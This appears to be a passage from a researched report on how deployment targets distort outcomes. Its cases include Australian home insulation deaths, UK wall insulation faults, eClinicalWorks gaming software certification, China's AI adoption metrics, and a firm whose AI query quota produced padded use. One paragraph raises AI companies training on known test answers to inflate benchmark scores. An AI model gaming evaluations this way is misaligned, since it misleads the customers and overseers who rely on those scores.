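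Cruise risked losing a lot of business if it was honest about the crash. Less than two months earlier, California had allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It was expanding to other cities in competition with Waymo, and General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025. That goal had a figure and a date, much like a government deployment target, but it was set by the company's owner.

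### How much of the risk do targets explain?

Cruise withheld safety information without being under a government quota. This one case isn't enough to establish how often companies do this, or whether a quota would have made Cruise behave worse. But if a Chinese robotaxi firm had done the same, critics would probably have blamed the 2030 target, and the Cruise case is a good reason to doubt that explanation.

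Official targets seem to explain little of the risk from self-driving cars so far. China had already met its level 2 target when Xiaomi launched its car, and officials missed the level 3 date without loosening the requirements for permits. Dubai and Japan were far behind their targets for new driverless services, but neither appears to have rushed them. The desire to sell cars and win permits explains the exaggerated advertising, the unfinished software and the false report more directly.

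The targets may still have contributed in less visible ways, by attracting investment and showing companies that the government wanted them to move fast. Stronger evidence would be a memo showing that a ministry delayed the level 2 standard to protect the sales share, or a record of a city offering a carmaker money to reach a quota by a certain date. The risk from the targets would also grow if a government attached penalties to the level 4 goals, because companies are so far from those goals that they could meet them only by taking big risks or changing what counts as driverless.

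## Home insulation and health records, two rushed programmes that were investigated

In February 2009, during the global financial crisis, Australia and the United States began stimulus programmes meant to get a technology adopted quickly. Australia paid for home insulation, and the United States paid doctors to keep their records on computers. Officials in both countries later investigated what had gone wrong. In Australia, a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, examined whether the government had moved too fast.

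### Insulating 2.2 million Australian homes

The Home Insulation Program had a budget of A$2.8 billion, part of a A$42 billion stimulus plan, according to the trade site Architecture & Design. The government wanted to insulate 2.2 million homes. According to an inquiry by the Parliament of Australia, it launched the programme on 3 February 2009, planned to open it fully on 1 July, and expected to spend all the money by December 2011.

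Before the insulation programme, companies had insulated 65,000 to 70,000 homes a year. Under the programme they insulated about 1.2 million in little more than a year, so they needed many new workers. Officials had first intended to require training for installers, but they relaxed this before the full programme opened, so that an untrained person could work under a supervisor with the right skills. This resembles the crew's choice in the 100-hour example, except that officials made it for a whole industry.

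Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010. Matthew Fuller, Mitchell Sweeney and 16-year-old Rueben Barnes died from electric shocks, and Marcus Wilson died from heat exhaustion.

Roof spaces often contain live cables, and a metal staple can pierce one. The danger is greatest with aluminium foil insulation, because foil conducts electricity, so a whole sheet can become live. Climate Control News' *Insulation program represents a litany of failures* reports that Ian Hanger, who led the Royal Commission, criticised the government for allowing foil at all. The government ended the programme on 19 February 2010.

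### What the Royal Commission concluded about speed

Hanger reported in 2014 that the programme had been "unduly rushed". According to The Conversation's *Tragic accidents by design*, he wrote that each death "would, and should, not have occurred" if the government had designed and run the programme properly. SBS's *Batts bureaucrats could face repercussions* reports his view that the government had sacrificed planning for speed. In its *Committee comments*, the Senate committee that investigated earlier had also criticised the haste to start the full programme by 1 July.

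Hanger blamed more than speed, calling the causes "multifactorial" and listing seven failings, according to *Royal Commission Says Home Insulation Program Was Poorly Planned And Poorly Implemented* (2014). These included the tension between insulating homes and stimulating the economy, and the fact that the environment department was ill-equipped to run such a large programme.

More time would have fixed some of these failings but not others. Training takes time, so relaxing the training requirements was a fairly direct result of the hurry. Officials could have banned foil on the original schedule, because installers could have used other materials with very little delay. With more time, though, officials might have looked harder at the danger.

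The target of insulating 2.2 million homes probably caused little of the harm. Installers completed more than half of them in the first year of a programme due to last nearly three, so nobody had to rush to reach the total. The deadline of 1 July 2009 for officials to have a national scheme working was more important. After that date, installers had a reason to hurry because they earned more by finishing more houses.

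The Conversation's *Insulation royal commission exposes fatal market flaws* puts more weight on the decision to offer a rebate that was easy to claim and leave oversight to start-up companies. This is compatible with haste also being a cause, since a rebate is quick to set up.

Independent Australia's *Hanger's HIP royal commission* objects that Hanger called no experts on economic stimulus. Recessions also kill people, and a slower programme might have done less to prevent one. This is a fair point, but it only justifies spending money quickly. While it trained installers, the government could have spent the money on something less dangerous, such as the cash payments to households that were already part of the stimulus plan.

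### More fires, but perhaps a lower rate

The programme also became notorious for house fires. Officials had linked 174 fires to it by June 2010, according to the Parliament of Australia, and the count later reached 224, of which 30 caused structural damage. Before the programme, about 85 fires a year involved insulation.

The news site Crikey argued from a count of 197 fires that the fire rate had fallen, because installers were doing so much more work.

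| | Before the programme | Under the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Installations | 65,000 a year | 1.21 million |
| Fires | 85 a year | 197 |
| Fires per 100,000 installations | 131 | 16 |

At the old rate, 1.21 million installations would have led to about 1,580 fires. The number of fires more than doubled, but by this measure the rate fell by almost 90%.

However, this comparison makes the programme look safer than it was, because the 85 earlier fires included fires in homes insulated years before, whereas the 197 came only from new work. Crikey noted in an earlier version of its calculation that about 3.18 million homes already had insulation in 2008. A fairer comparison would exclude fires in those homes, but the published totals don't separate them.

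The 65,000 yearly installations before the programme would have had to cause about 11 fires soon after the work to match the programme's rate of 16 per 100,000. The programme was safer than what came before if those earlier installations caused more than 11 of the 85 fires, and more dangerous if they caused fewer.

Figures from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, help with this but don't settle it. Crikey reported that, in CSIRO's data, most fires under the programme came soon after installation, tailing off over 8 to 12 months. CSIRO put the risk after that period at about 2.5 fires per 100,000 homes, according to a government update on Pattens' *Home insulation safety plan update*. If the 3.18 million older homes had the same risk each year, they would account for about 80 of the 85 fires. New work would then have caused only about 5, and the programme would have roughly doubled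 the risk.

A later news report, archived by News Sniffer, gives CSIRO's rate as 1.07 fires per 100,000 households a year. At that rate, the older homes would account for only 34 fires, leaving 51 from new work, and the programme would have cut the risk by about four-fifths. CSIRO concluded that the rate under the programme was lower than the comparable rate before it. That is the best available answer, but safety inspections also improved the programme's later record by finding and fixing some of the hazards. CSIRO found that 24% of homes didn't meet building standards.

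Crikey also says that only South Australia had regulated the industry before the programme, and that rules increased as the programme went on. If so, the government may have made insulation work safer by expanding the industry, although it should have introduced the rules first.

Greg Hunt, the opposition's environment spokesman, said the programme was "not worth one house fire" (quoted in Melbourne Urbanist's *Did Peter Garrett get it right after all?*, 2010). Home insulation had been causing house fires since long before 2009, so that standard would have ruled it out even without the programme.

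A lower fire rate is a good answer to people who cite the number of fires as proof of careless work, but it doesn't excuse the four deaths, which had different causes. The number of deaths alone doesn't show that the work had become more dangerous either. Four deaths in 1.21 million installations is about one in 300,000, and at that rate an industry insulating 65,000 homes a year would have a death only about every five years. The case against the government is based on the specific precautions it dropped or never took.

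### Faulty wall insulation in Britain

Britain has had similar trouble more recently. Under ECO4, the fourth version of the Energy Company Obligation, energy suppliers had to pay for home improvements that would cut household bills by a total of £224 million a year. The government also set a target of 90,000 wall insulation measures between April 2022 and March 2026.

The National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025) reports on inspections under ECO4 and a smaller scheme. Inspectors found major faults in 98% of homes with external wall insulation and 29% of those with internal wall insulation. Most of the faults made the insulation work badly, often with a risk of damp and mould. Inspectors found an immediate risk to health or safety in 6% of the external cases and 2% of the internal ones.

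These figures are fairly reliable. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Solid wall insulation installed under ECO4 and GBIS* (2025) reports that surveyors inspected random samples of 378 and 380 homes, giving 95% confidence intervals of 96 to 99% and 25 to 34%. Officials contacted about 3,800 households to get these samples, and people with damp walls may have been more willing to let a surveyor in. But that could explain a rate of 98% only if nearly everyone with sound insulation had refused or ignored the offer.

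By March 2025, with a quarter of the time left, suppliers had paid for 69,000 wall insulation measures under ECO4. That was 77% of the target, so officials could have reported that the programme was on schedule. If the fault rates that inspectors found applied to all of these measures, only about 31,000 were free of major faults.

The National Audit Office suggests that the likely causes were poor skills, confusion about standards and companies cutting corners, and doesn't list the target of 90,000 among them. Suppliers paid installers according to the predicted savings on bills, so an installer could earn more by exaggerating the savings or spending less on the work. The coordinators who were supposed to check each project often worked for the installer, so they had a reason to approve bad work.

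Rapid growth in ECO4 installations weakened the checks on their quality. Installations rose from 88,505 in the first year to 308,889 in the third, but TrustMark, the company responsible for monitoring quality, didn't have all its data analysis working until late 2024. TrustMark relied mainly on a £45 fee for each registered installation, so it had to build its systems before it received the money.

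Installers could also game the inspections. Certification bodies had to inspect only 3 to 7% of an installer's external wall insulation, with higher rates for installers that had done badly. An installer could stay near 3% by moving to a new body or joining several at once. Repairs normally cost up to £18,000 a home. At a 3% inspection rate, an installer that repaired only the homes that failed inspection would pay an average of at most £540 for each home it insulated, so any shortcut that saved more than that would be profitable.

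Two schemes that the government funded directly and supervised more closely had a much lower fault rate of 11.7% (Brearley, 2026, *PAC report on energy efficiency installations*). They covered the same kind of work in the same period. This suggests that the main problem was how the government paid for and supervised ECO4, rather than an unavoidable problem with insulating walls at scale.

Some companies may not have done the work at all. Ofgem, the energy regulator, estimated that businesses had falsified claims for between 5,600 and 16,500 homes, worth £56 million to £165 million. In April 2026 the Serious Fraud Office began investigating three companies and made four arrests. It suspects that energy companies lost at least £44 million to claims for little or no work (*SFO launch appeal into suspected home heating & insulation fraud*).

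In June 2026 ministers promised a public register of approved installers and a ban on those that repeatedly do bad work, according to Construction Enquirer's *Approved installer register to tackle home insulation scandal* (2026). The government has also offered a free inspection to every household with external wall insulation from the two schemes. A ban gives installers more to lose from bad work, but it depends on inspectors finding that work.

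### Paying American doctors to use electronic records

The American programme came from the HITECH Act, which Congress passed as part of the 2009 stimulus. The law set a goal of an electronic health record for every American by 2014. The government paid doctors for "meaningful use" of software that had passed a certification test, so buying computers was not enough.

A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. From 2015 Medicare also cut its payments to doctors who didn't take part, which put more pressure on them to meet the target.

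Doctors had to meet 15 core objectives and 5 of 10 optional ones in Stage 1, and 17 core objectives and 3 of 6 optional ones in Stage 2. Many objectives had a percentage threshold. For example, doctors had to send more than 40% of eligible prescriptions electronically in Stage 1 and more than 50% in Stage 2.

Thresholds like these make it harder to get paid for software that nobody uses. But doctors reported their own results, usually with figures the software calculated, and the company that sold it wanted its customers to qualify.

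### The software that knew sixteen drug codes

eClinicalWorks was one of the largest sellers of health-record software. For Stage 2, its software had to send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard set of codes that identifies each drug, form and dose. Testers published their test scripts in advance, and the scripts used 16 drugs.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention*, the company typed those 16 codes into the software it submitted for testing, instead of connecting the software to the full set. It passed in July 2013 and again in May 2015, when the certification body retested it with the same 16 codes, although it still didn't send RxNorm codes for real prescriptions. Most customers didn't have that feature until August 2016.

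Testing a random selection of drugs would have exposed this. Even if the company had entered half of all the codes, its chance of passing a test on 16 randomly chosen codes would have been one in 65,536. The second test was particularly weak because it could only confirm that the software still passed the first one.

An AI company that knows a test's questions in advance can similarly train its product on the answers. This can also happen unintentionally if the model's training data includes a published test. In either case, a good score may show only that the product can handle the test, and customers will find out how it handles other tasks when they use it.

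Other faults endangered patients more than the missing codes did. The company sent other drug codes in place of the missing ones, but some were wrong, and in 2016 it warned customers that a pharmacy might dispense the wrong drug or strength. It also warned that screens sometimes showed another patient's information, and that changing a prescription to suit a patient could switch off the check for dangerous drug interactions. The government alleged that the company had released software without adequate testing and relied too much on customers to find the faults. The complaint describes these risks but doesn't identify a patient who came to harm.

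The company also allegedly misreported how doctors used its software. Doctors had to give patients a summary after more than half of their office visits, but the software counted each patient only once. A doctor who saw 100 patients three times each and gave each one summary could report 100% when the true figure was 33%. One employee wrote in an internal email that "we've known for a long time" that the count should include every visit.

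In 2017 the company and three of its founders agreed to pay $154.92 million, and three employees agreed to pay a total of $80,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. They settled without any finding of liability. The company also had to hire outside experts to review its software quality for five years. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, started the case and received about $30 million.

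Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) said that the allegations arguably read like a list of "hyper-technical critiques". That is reasonable for some of the allegations, but not for the one about the 16 codes, if the company did what the government alleged.

The government's payments gave eClinicalWorks a strong motive to cheat on certification, because its customers couldn't collect them without certified software. Competition added to that motive. The government alleged that the company also paid customers up to $500 for each new doctor they referred, a practice unrelated to certification. The 2014 goal may have made the programme more urgent, but the government didn't allege in its complaint that the company cheated to meet a government deadline.

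### Later settlements and the programme's benefits

Other companies settled similar cases, also without findings of liability. Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million in 2019, after the government alleged that it had modified the software it used in its certification test. Modernizing Medicine agreed to pay $45 million in 2022. NextGen agreed to pay $31 million in 2023, after the government alleged that it had passed its test with the help of an extra program designed only for that purpose. Former users of eClinicalWorks software brought a second whistleblower case against that company, *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC*, which was still before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia in 2025.

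More than one company gamed the test, but these cases don't show that the whole programme failed. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that could receive the payments with hospitals that couldn't. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 14.2 points a year after it began. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore seem to have added about 8 points a year. Most deployment targets have much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

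Electronic records may also have eventually saved lives. *Electronic Health Records Associated with Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) found that hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates among Medicare patients at the start of the study, but the rates fell as the systems matured. Hospitals that adopted more functions may have been improving in other ways too, so the software may not account for all of the decline.

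## AI adoption targets and how progress is counted

American officials wrote long definitions of "meaningful use" before they paid doctors to use electronic records. Governments that set targets for the use of artificial intelligence have mostly not defined use first. China set the largest such target in force in late 2026 without specifying how to measure it.

### China's 70% by 2027

In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. Under the plan, as translated by a Georgetown University centre, the "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices" and intelligent agents is to exceed 70% by 2027, and their "adoption rate" is to exceed 90% by 2030. Smart devices include AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots, home devices and wearables. Agents are programs that carry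 out tasks with some independence.

The translators introduced the change from "penetration" to "adoption". The Chinese text of the plan uses the same term in both places, 应用普及率, which roughly means how widely use has spread. It also adds 等 ("and so on") after "agents", so the list of what counts is open-ended. Xinhua's *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (2026) restated the 2030 goal as covering devices, agents and "related applications", and reported that the rate "could" pass 90%.

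The United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research centre in Sydney, pointed out that there was no guidance on how to measure penetration. Some journalists supplied their own definitions. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reported a target for 70% of the population, or nearly a billion people, to use AI by 2027, although the State Council had not mentioned the population.

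Adoption figures depend heavily on the definition used. Suppose AI phones rise from 20% of sales to 40%, 60% and 80% over the next three years, and everybody keeps a phone for four years. At the end of the fourth year, AI phones are 80% of sales but only 50% of the phones in use. For software, the Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* reports more than 700 million generative AI users in the first half of 2026. That is about half of China's 1.4 billion people and nearly two thirds of its roughly 1.1 billion internet users. The share using agents could be much lower, since many of them may only ask a chatbot questions.

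*5G 应用发展主要指标*, an earlier Chinese government list of targets for the 5G mobile network standard, has a column explaining each target. The 40% target for individuals meant 5G phone users divided by the national population. The 35% target for industry meant large industrial firms that used 5G in production or operations, divided by all large industrial firms, with a note on which firms counted as large. These definitions would have let an outsider check the calculation, but they still left room for gaming, because a factory with one 5G camera could count the same as one that ran on 5G throughout.

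### Who answers for the number

The targets in China's AI plans may be deliberately vague. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that targets in such plans are often too vague to measure because they work as signals. Sheehan compares the process to a call and response, in which the leadership announces a priority and officials and companies across the country look for ways to act on it. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, likewise calls the percentage targets aspirational and says provincial and industry plans give more detailed instructions.

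The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, is in charge of AI Plus. Nobody is fined if penetration reaches only 60% in 2027, ten points short of the target. But according to Sheehan, officials who do something to advance AI can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Officials therefore have more reason to worry about having no AI project to show than about missing the target.

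That kind of pressure leads to projects of very mixed value. After an earlier national AI plan in 2017, a Beijing district police branch spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people through security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. Sheehan thinks many such projects were wasteful on their own but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry's development. He also acknowledges that governments sometimes use these plans to claim credit for progress that was happening anyway.

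Local governments have less money this time because their income from land sales has fallen, so adding resources, one of the five responses to a target, has become harder for them. Changing the definition is unusually easy because they don't have to withdraw an old one first.

### Counting software firms and suppliers

China's industry ministry has since set targets that are easier to count. A circular of 31 August 2026 calls for a national pool of 3,000 AI service providers by the end of 2027, according to Chu's *China launches special action to cultivate AI application service providers* (2026). Each province with a national AI pilot zone must have at least 100 in its own pool. In September the ministry added a plan for AI to "cover" 20,000 larger software firms by 2028, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Sets 2030 Targets to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Integration*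 (2026). The ministry also wants 100 projects to upgrade software firms, 100 showcase applications for agents and at least five major open-source projects.

The names in a pool are easy to count, but a name shows only that an official listed the company. A province with 80 real AI suppliers could reach 100 by adding 20 ordinary software firms that resell another company's chatbot, if the entry standards allowed it. The ministry said it would form the national pool "in due course" on the basis of such standards. Too few provinces have a minimum of 100 for a proper statistical test of whether their counts cluster just above it. Still, if most of them report between 100 and 105 companies, the ministry should ask to see the lists.

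"Cover" is looser, because a software firm might count as covered if its programmers use AI every day or if one of them once attended a demonstration. The ministry also wants firms to build security testing into the whole process of writing software, but ChinaTechNews reports no number for that. If the ministry rewards local officials for the number of firms covered, the multitasking problem would lead them to put less effort into the testing.

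| Target | What it counts | Due | Responsible | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus, China | Over 70%, then over 90%, "penetration" of smart devices and agents | 2027 and 2030 | Planning agency, with local governments | No stated penalty; officials' careers may suffer |
| Software plan, China | 20,000 larger software firms "covered" | 2028 | Industry ministry | No known penalty |
| Supplier pool, China | 3,000 listed AI service providers | End of 2027 | Industry ministry and provinces | No known penalty |
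| Digital Decade, EU | 75% of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI | 2030 | EU institutions and member states | At most a "structured dialogue" |

The EU's definition is clear but broad, since a firm can count toward the target without using any AI.

Other governments measure adoption differently. South Korea's 2024 national strategy aimed for AI adoption of 70% in industry and 95% in the public sector by 2030. Japan's cabinet adopted a plan in December 2025 to eventually raise the share of the public who use AI to 80%. Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, wants an "AI-native" government by 2027 and counts AI systems. It plans more than 200.

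In August 2023 the US Defense Department announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other systems within two years. By the deadline it had fielded hundreds. Progress towards a number of machines is easier to count than "penetration", so a missed target is harder to hide.

### Has AI reached 80% of China's key industries?

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries had exceeded 80%, citing data from the planning agency. It didn't name the industries or explain the rate. A reader who remembers the 70% target might conclude that China had met it a year early.

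Other official figures from 2026 are much lower.

| Figure | What it describes | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | "Overall penetration" in key industries | Planning agency |
| 34.2% | Use of AI in "key scenarios" in manufacturing | State industrial research centre |
| Over 30% | Larger manufacturers that use AI | Industry ministry |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers that use large AI models | State industrial research centre |

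"Larger" manufacturers are generally those with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the 34.2% adoption rate was 5.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Eastmoney's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026) quotes the national statistics bureau, which put the same measure at just over a third in October. The industry ministry's figure of over 30% comes from People's Daily Online.

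All of these figures could be accurate. Take ten industries with 100 firms each, and suppose that in eight of them 30 firms use AI, each for two of its ten main tasks. In the other two industries nobody uses it. An official could then report any of three rates:

- 80% of industries use AI.
- 24% of firms use AI.
- 4.8% of main tasks involve AI.

The planning agency may also have given more weight to big firms, or chosen industries where AI is common, such as finance and telecoms. Manufacturing would then lag behind the other industries. Economic Daily reports that China's most advanced "smart factories" use AI in more than 70% of their business scenarios, so a sample of leading firms would produce a very high figure.

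Officials' statements from around the same time fit the lower figures better. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), which covers the agency's 3 November press conference, does not mention the 80% figure, though news stories often omit details. Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, told the newspaper that strict demands for data and reliability, varied production lines and cost made AI projects hard to deploy at scale in manufacturing. This would be surprising if four in five manufacturers had already done so. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reports that at the same event the agency promised guidelines for classifying uses of AI, so its categories may not have been settled.

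An independent survey asking a random sample of Chinese firms what they use AI for could resolve this, but nobody appears to have published one. All the figures in the table come from state bodies, and the industry ministry both promotes AI in factories and reports how many factories use it. The nearest outside comparison is Europe, where almost 20% of firms used AI in 2025, so a figure of just over 30% for larger Chinese manufacturers a year later is believable. The 80% figure can't be compared with anything until the agency publishes its method.

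There is no good reason to rely on the 80% figure, although there is also no good evidence that it is false. Officials would be misreporting progress if they used it to claim that the 2027 target had been met, because the State Council set that target for devices and agents, not industries. Chinese mayors' false growth figures were exposed using night-time lights, but there is no equivalent check for AI use.

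Companies that run language models can precisely count the tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the models read and write. According to ChinaTechNews, China processed more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. This total can't substitute for a measure of useful adoption, because pointless questions use tokens too.

Arcesati suggests checking whether output per worker rises in each industry. This measure is closer to what the government wants and harder to inflate, but it changes slowly and many things besides AI affect it. It would suit a review in 2030 better than a progress report in 2027.

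### Data centres built for the indicators

There is more direct evidence that targets have distorted the building of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the research firm Trivium China, writes that local governments "raced to build data centers" to meet regional digital targets and national performance indicators. They often did this without considering the local power grid, the supply of renewable energy or the demand for computing.

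This is gaming rather than false reporting, because the buildings are real but the indicator measured capacity, when the government wanted computing that people would use. Chinese cities that had fallen behind their growth targets similarly borrowed and built.

Schaefer's account is an expert's summary. It gives no figures for empty data centres and cites no document in which an official names an indicator as the reason for building one. Officials also had other motives, such as attracting investment. But the central government's response supports the account. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for "orderly construction" of computing infrastructure, which Schaefer interprets as the central government taking back control over where capacity goes. The plan also includes a national network to send work to underused data centres, which would be unnecessary if all data centres were busy.

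Schaefer connects the waste to a situation in which many state-owned firms and agencies run their own small data centres instead of renting from a large cloud company, and all compete for the same scarce AI chips. A target that counts data centres makes this worse, because ten small ones count for more than one large one that could do the same work.

Something similar may be happening with the software. State firms and local governments rushed to adopt the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025, and Sheehan cites an assessment that their use of it was "shallow, narrow, and slow". Some Chinese experts now warn against repeating this. Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute in China, told Xinhua that education, healthcare and public administration should expand their use of AI steadily and avoid adopting it just because others have.

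### A company that required 200 queries a month

None of these national figures records what people did with the AI they were counted as using. Gong and colleagues could see this at one company, which makes medical devices in China and has about 9,000 workers, because they had the text and time of every query. On 1 March 2025 the company gave its office, sales and research staff an AI assistant built on DeepSeek and trained on its own documents. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

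By the end of March, only 14.8% of the staff had sent a query. On 31 March the chief executive's office therefore set a binding target for about 5,000 employees, each of whom had to send at least 200 queries a month. The penalty was a formal warning for the first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failure.

In April 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. By the end of June the total had reached 59.1%. The company imposed the rule everywhere at once, so there is no comparison group, but a jump that large straight after the order is hard to explain otherwise. About two fifths of employees missed the target, having still not sent one query after three months under threat of a fine.

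Those who did use the assistant aimed for the target of 200 queries a month. Active users' monthly totals were exactly 200 in 12% of cases and no more than 220 in 95%. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the company, reports that warnings began only below 180 queries, so an employee who cared only about the penalty could have stopped there. The cluster at exactly 200 suggests that many people treated the announced figure as the task itself.

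Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7 to 8% in the last few days. People's need for help from a database doesn't usually more than double at the end of a month, so the timing also suggests that some queries were made for other reasons.

The content of the queries is the most direct evidence of padding. Under the 200-query rule, 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee that month. They used a language model to classify queries as work-related or not, and its classifications closely matched those of three human readers on 1,000 queries. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer. But the true share of padding could be higher than 31%, because the test for repetition missed queries with even one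 word changed, and pointless questions about work counted as useful.

### What disappeared when the target fell to 100

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters cut the requirement to 100 without having looked at what people were typing. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight switched between August and December, and 15 kept enforcing the old target for the rest of the year.

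This muddle created the comparison that the original order lacked. For each employee in each month, Gong and colleagues estimated

outcome = employee's usual level + effect of that month + β × (1 if the lower target applied, otherwise 0) + chance

Here β is the effect of the lower target. The method assumes the branches that switched would otherwise have followed the same path as those that didn't. The two groups had similar staff and earlier use, and their trends didn't differ noticeably before the switch.

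| Outcome per employee per month | Effect of the lower target | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | 5.8 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | 3.1 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | about +7% | about 3 points |

Total use fell by 30% of the average under the lower target, and about 90% of the fall was padding. Anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that adoption had declined. The estimated change in useful queries was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −12 to +6, so the lower target may have reduced useful work. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss grew and became marginally significant. However, queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 a month.

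People still aimed for the threshold, with 11% of active users' monthly totals at exactly 100. But a quarter of the totals were now above 110, compared with only 5% above 220 under the old rule. The share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18%. Even staff who had tried the assistant before it was required cut back on padding, which suggests that the higher target had led willing users to game it too.

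The rise in sales is the most striking result and needs the most caution. It comes from just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, and the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%. The result didn't depend on any one branch, but saved time can hardly explain it. If a padded query takes two minutes, sending 100 fewer saves about three hours a month, or 2% of working time. Salespeople may have gained more than those hours suggest because the rush to fill the quota came at the end of the month, when they might otherwise have been closing deals. They may also have used the assistant better. Gong and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations.

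The study doesn't show that the company would have done better with no target, because every branch had one from April. Few employees had used the assistant before the order, and a requirement of 100 may have kept most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. The study also doesn't show that 100 was the best number, because nobody tried 50.

It also covers only one firm. A government rarely fines individuals for using too little AI, and a ministry several levels above the user would find it much harder to read the queries. The closest parallel is probably a state-owned company whose managers must report AI use to a ministry and pass the demand down to their staff. The padding could be worse there, because each level would have its own reason to accept a favorable number.

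Gong and colleagues measured gaming and sales, but not safety. They didn't observe whether employees acted on the assistant's answers, or whether those hurrying to reach 200 checked the answers less carefully.

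## How to judge and set an AI deployment target

AI differs from trains and reactors in ways that affect how much harm a rushed rollout can do and how likely anyone is to notice.

### What carries over from trains and reactors

A government can withdraw AI much faster than it can rebuild a railway. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that in March 2026, after use of an AI agent called OpenClaw surged, Chinese authorities warned state firms and agencies not to install it on office computers and told several of them to report existing copies for possible removal. Being able to withdraw AI quickly limits how long a mistake lasts, but it also gives officials an excuse to deploy it before testing it.

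Turning a system off also depends on someone controlling the copies. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), a review of China's top 100 hospitals, found 58 installations of the Chinese model DeepSeek, at least 37 of which were private, each run for a single hospital. A regulator would have to ask each of those hospitals to turn off its own copy.

Most AI tools also go into use without a licence. China's rules for generative AI mostly bind the companies that supply models and put few duties on the hospitals that install them. This gets useful tools to patients sooner. But nobody has the job of refusing permission, and an investigator may find no skipped test because nobody required one. An AI deployment target can therefore do harm without leaving evidence such as a cancelled brake test.

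AI failures are also harder to see than train crashes. If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI tool, the result looks like any other wrong diagnosis. In a 2025 paper in the medical journal JAMA, a team including Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University warned of DeepSeek's "plausible but factually incorrect outputs". The team feared that some doctors would trust such outputs too much and that careful ones would lose time checking them, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). A lack of reported accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI tool than for a railway. But software can record every question and answer, so investigators could have better records than they had at Wenzhou if someone keeps the logs and lets outsiders read them.

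Finally, one faulty update can reach every user at once. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a serious software fault in a given year. If the clinics use unrelated software, about ten will have a fault each year, and regulators will learn from those ten. If they all share one program, the average number of faults per year is the same, but all 1,000 clinics will fail together about once a century, and the program will probably have a perfect record until then.

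Shared software also makes safety work easier. One good test covers every copy, and a repair can spread as quickly as a fault, as it did when Xiaomi updated nearly 117,000 cars. A government can keep much of this advantage and reduce the danger of a widespread fault by sending each update to 20 clinics before the other 980. Some faults will still appear only at certain clinics, because clinics have different patients and record systems. AHRQ, the American agency for health-care quality, advises hospitals to develop their own ways of assessing and monitoring AI.

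### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

In the review of 100 top hospitals, the first installation of DeepSeek was on 10 February 2025, less than four weeks after the model's release. A month later 33 of the hospitals had it, and by late June 48 did. They wanted it mainly for medical decisions, with 60% of the installations intended to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatment or drugs.

Hospitals said little about safety. They mentioned testing DeepSeek before use for 21 of the 58 installations (36%), gave results for 13, and named a risk for five. The hospitals that gave results reported 90 to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, while published studies that checked DeepSeek against known answers found 62 to 89%. Hospitals may have tested it on easier cases, but readers can't check this because no hospital explained its test method.

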